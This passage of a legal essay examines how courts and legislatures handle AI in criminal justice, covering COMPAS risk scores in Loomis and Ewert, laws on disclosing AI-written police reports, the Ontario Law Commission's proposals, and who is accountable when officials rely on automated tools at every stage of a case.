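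Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk. The trial judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he couldn't test the scores' accuracy because the vendor kept its method secret, that the scores described groups and not him, and that the tool took his sex into account.

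The court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may consider the scores when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and what conditions to set. She may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. She must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

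The distinction makes less difference than it seems to. If a judge relies partly on the score to find that Mercer can't be supervised safely in the community, she will probably send him to prison, even though the score isn't allowed to determine that. She can also easily give independent reasons, since nearly every felony is serious and most defendants have some kind of record. Loomis lost partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

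The court also required written warnings in any presentence report that includes the scores. They must tell the judge that:

- the vendor treats the method as a trade secret
- the scores are based on group data
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders too high
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its developers had not designed it for sentencing

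These warnings give the judge reasons for doubt but no way to act on them. If she knows only that a tool may rate Black defendants too high, she can't tell whether a particular score is five points too high or exactly right.

Canada's Supreme Court took a different approach two years later in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). A Métis prisoner had challenged the tools that the federal prison service used to estimate his risk of reoffending. The law required the service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The court ruled that the service had broken this duty because it had known for years of concerns that the tools might not work for Indigenous people and had not checked. Under *Ewert*, the agency must find out whether its tools work, which it has the data and money to do, whereas under *Loomis* the judge has to guess.

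### Disclosure of AI-written reports and of the tools themselves

Utah and California require police to disclose the use of AI in their reports. Utah's 2025 law requires a notice that a report contains AI-generated content, and the author must certify that he has checked the report for accuracy. Under California's Senate Bill 524, in effect since January 2026, a report must name the program and state that AI wrote all or part of it, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The department must keep the AI's first draft as long as it keeps the final report. It must also keep a record of who used the program and which recordings the program drew on.

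In Utah, Mercer's lawyer would learn only that software had helped write the report. In California, she could ask for the draft and question the officer in court about anything he had added. Under California law, the draft is not the officer's own statement, so she couldn't treat a mistake in it as something he had said.

Disclosure rules for risk tools vary far more. Wisconsin's court thought it was enough that Loomis could check his answers and the public records behind his score. A 2019 Idaho law goes further. It opens the data and documents behind any pretrial risk tool to public inspection, lets a defendant see every calculation behind his own score, and bars vendors from claiming trade secrecy to avoid disclosure. Mercer could show in either state that he was in the hospital on the day he missed court, and in Idaho he could also argue that the formula gives a missed date too much weight.

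The defence also often gets very little information about facial recognition searches. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the search that had led police to him, including the software used, its error rates and the other candidates it had returned. A defence lawyer can't ask for these details unless she knows a search took place. Disclosure should therefore be automatic, as it is for AI-written reports in California.

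### Ontario's proposals

Canada has some general protections that apply whether or not an official uses AI. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Systemic Oversight* (2025) lists the prosecution's duty of disclosure, the requirement that bail and sentencing decisions be individualized, and the judge's role in excluding unreliable expert evidence. It also identifies weaknesses, including limited notice. But no Canadian government has passed laws specifically on AI in policing or criminal courts, according to the Commission's final report (quoted in So, 2026, *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice*). CBA National reports that prosecutors may already use approved prompts in Microsoft Copilot for research and legal memos, and that courts have used AI to help write judgments.

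The final report, which the Law Commission of Ontario released in October 2026, makes 29 recommendations. They are proposals to governments and public bodies, and none of them is law. The following would matter most in a criminal case:

- **Police:** Forces would report their use of AI to the Inspector General of Policing and the Law Enforcement Complaints Agency, which would publish a yearly account. A public registry would list the AI systems in use.
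- **Courts:** A law would protect judicial independence, and a joint federal and provincial committee would recommend rules for AI evidence.
- **Defence:** Legal Aid Ontario would get more money for cases that involve AI evidence and set up a centre to train lawyers and support test cases.
- **Every stage:** Agencies would disclose their AI systems and assess their effects before a dedicated supervisory body, and the law would sort systems into mandatory risk categories.

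The Commission's summary has no separate theme for bail or sentencing, so the general rules would cover a risk score. Those rules would be more or less strict depending on the category the legislature chose for the score. The province can't do all of this alone, because it shares responsibility for evidence rules with the federal government.

The money for defence lawyers may be the most useful of these proposals, because a right to inspect a formula does little to help a lawyer who has a hundred clients and nobody who can read it. Judges already have some guidance. In the same month, Mach (2026) reported in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* on an updated document meant to help federally appointed judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes.

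### A judge who always follows the score

Suppose Mercer's judge has followed the tool's recommendation in each of her last 200 cases. She had the authority to depart from it in any of them, and she signed every order.

The Law Enforcement Directive prohibits only solely automated decisions, so the first defence of the judge's orders is that she made them herself. European data protection regulators have rejected this argument under a similar rule in the EU's general privacy law. Their guidance requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's highest court went further and held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. If courts read the Directive the same way, Mercer's score could count as the decision even though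 a judge signed the order. But *SCHUFA* was about loans, and a judge who holds a hearing does more than a bank that checks a score.

It would be harder to show that she had broken the other rules. She would satisfy *Loomis* by adding some independent reasons. Article 14 mainly requires that she be able to override the tool. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting a clear standard for effective oversight as an unsolved problem. Colombia's and Kerala's rules would forbid what she does if the score has replaced her own reasoning, but somebody would have to prove that it had.

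Her record is some evidence. If, like the Dane County judge, she would agree with about 70 per cent of the recommendations without seeing them, and her cases were unrelated, the chance that she would agree 20 times in a row is 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. But if the recommendations were sensible enough that she would agree with 95 per cent of them, the chance would be about 36 per cent. A perfect record of agreement therefore means little unless the court knows what she would have decided alone, which it could learn from the random sample of first decisions suggested earlier.

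A reasonable legal test would look at what she did in the case being appealed as well as her record. If Mercer's lawyer told her about the hospital and she neither checked it nor explained why it didn't matter, she exercised no judgement on the point, and a higher court should send the case back. If she considered it and still agreed with the score, the decision was hers, even if it was her two-hundredth agreement in a row.

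Mercer would struggle to prove the pattern. An appeal court normally sees one order and its reasons, and none of the disclosure rules described here would clearly give him the judge's record of using the tool. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It will probably have little effect before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, and even then he would get an explanation of only his own case. Courts should publish how often each judge departs from the tool, with enough information about the cases to make the figures comparable.

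### Who is answerable when every stage used a tool

Suppose a false face match led to Mercer's arrest, an AI-drafted report repeated the match, a prosecutor relied on the report, and the new charge raised Mercer's risk score. Each official could say she had reasonably trusted the official before her.

Most of the law regulates these decisions separately. California makes the officer responsible for the report, *Loomis* makes the judge responsible for the reasons she gives, and the AI Act divides duties between the company that builds a system and the agency that uses it, but nobody is responsible for the combined result. In the United States, people usually can't sue judges for damages over their rulings or prosecutors over their charging decisions. A wrongly accused person is therefore left mainly with a claim against the police, even if a prosecutor or judge could have caught the mistake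 quickly.

The law could make each official responsible for checking the fact that matters most to her own decision, and for passing on any correction. Making her liable for all earlier errors would be less practical and unfair, since a judge with four minutes can't reinvestigate a burglary. The file would need a log of every AI output in the case, who relied on it and what they checked. California already requires part of such a log for police reports. With a full log, the prosecutor who discovered that the face match was wrong could see that the report and the risk score both depended on it, and would have to tell the judge before Mercer spent another night in jail.
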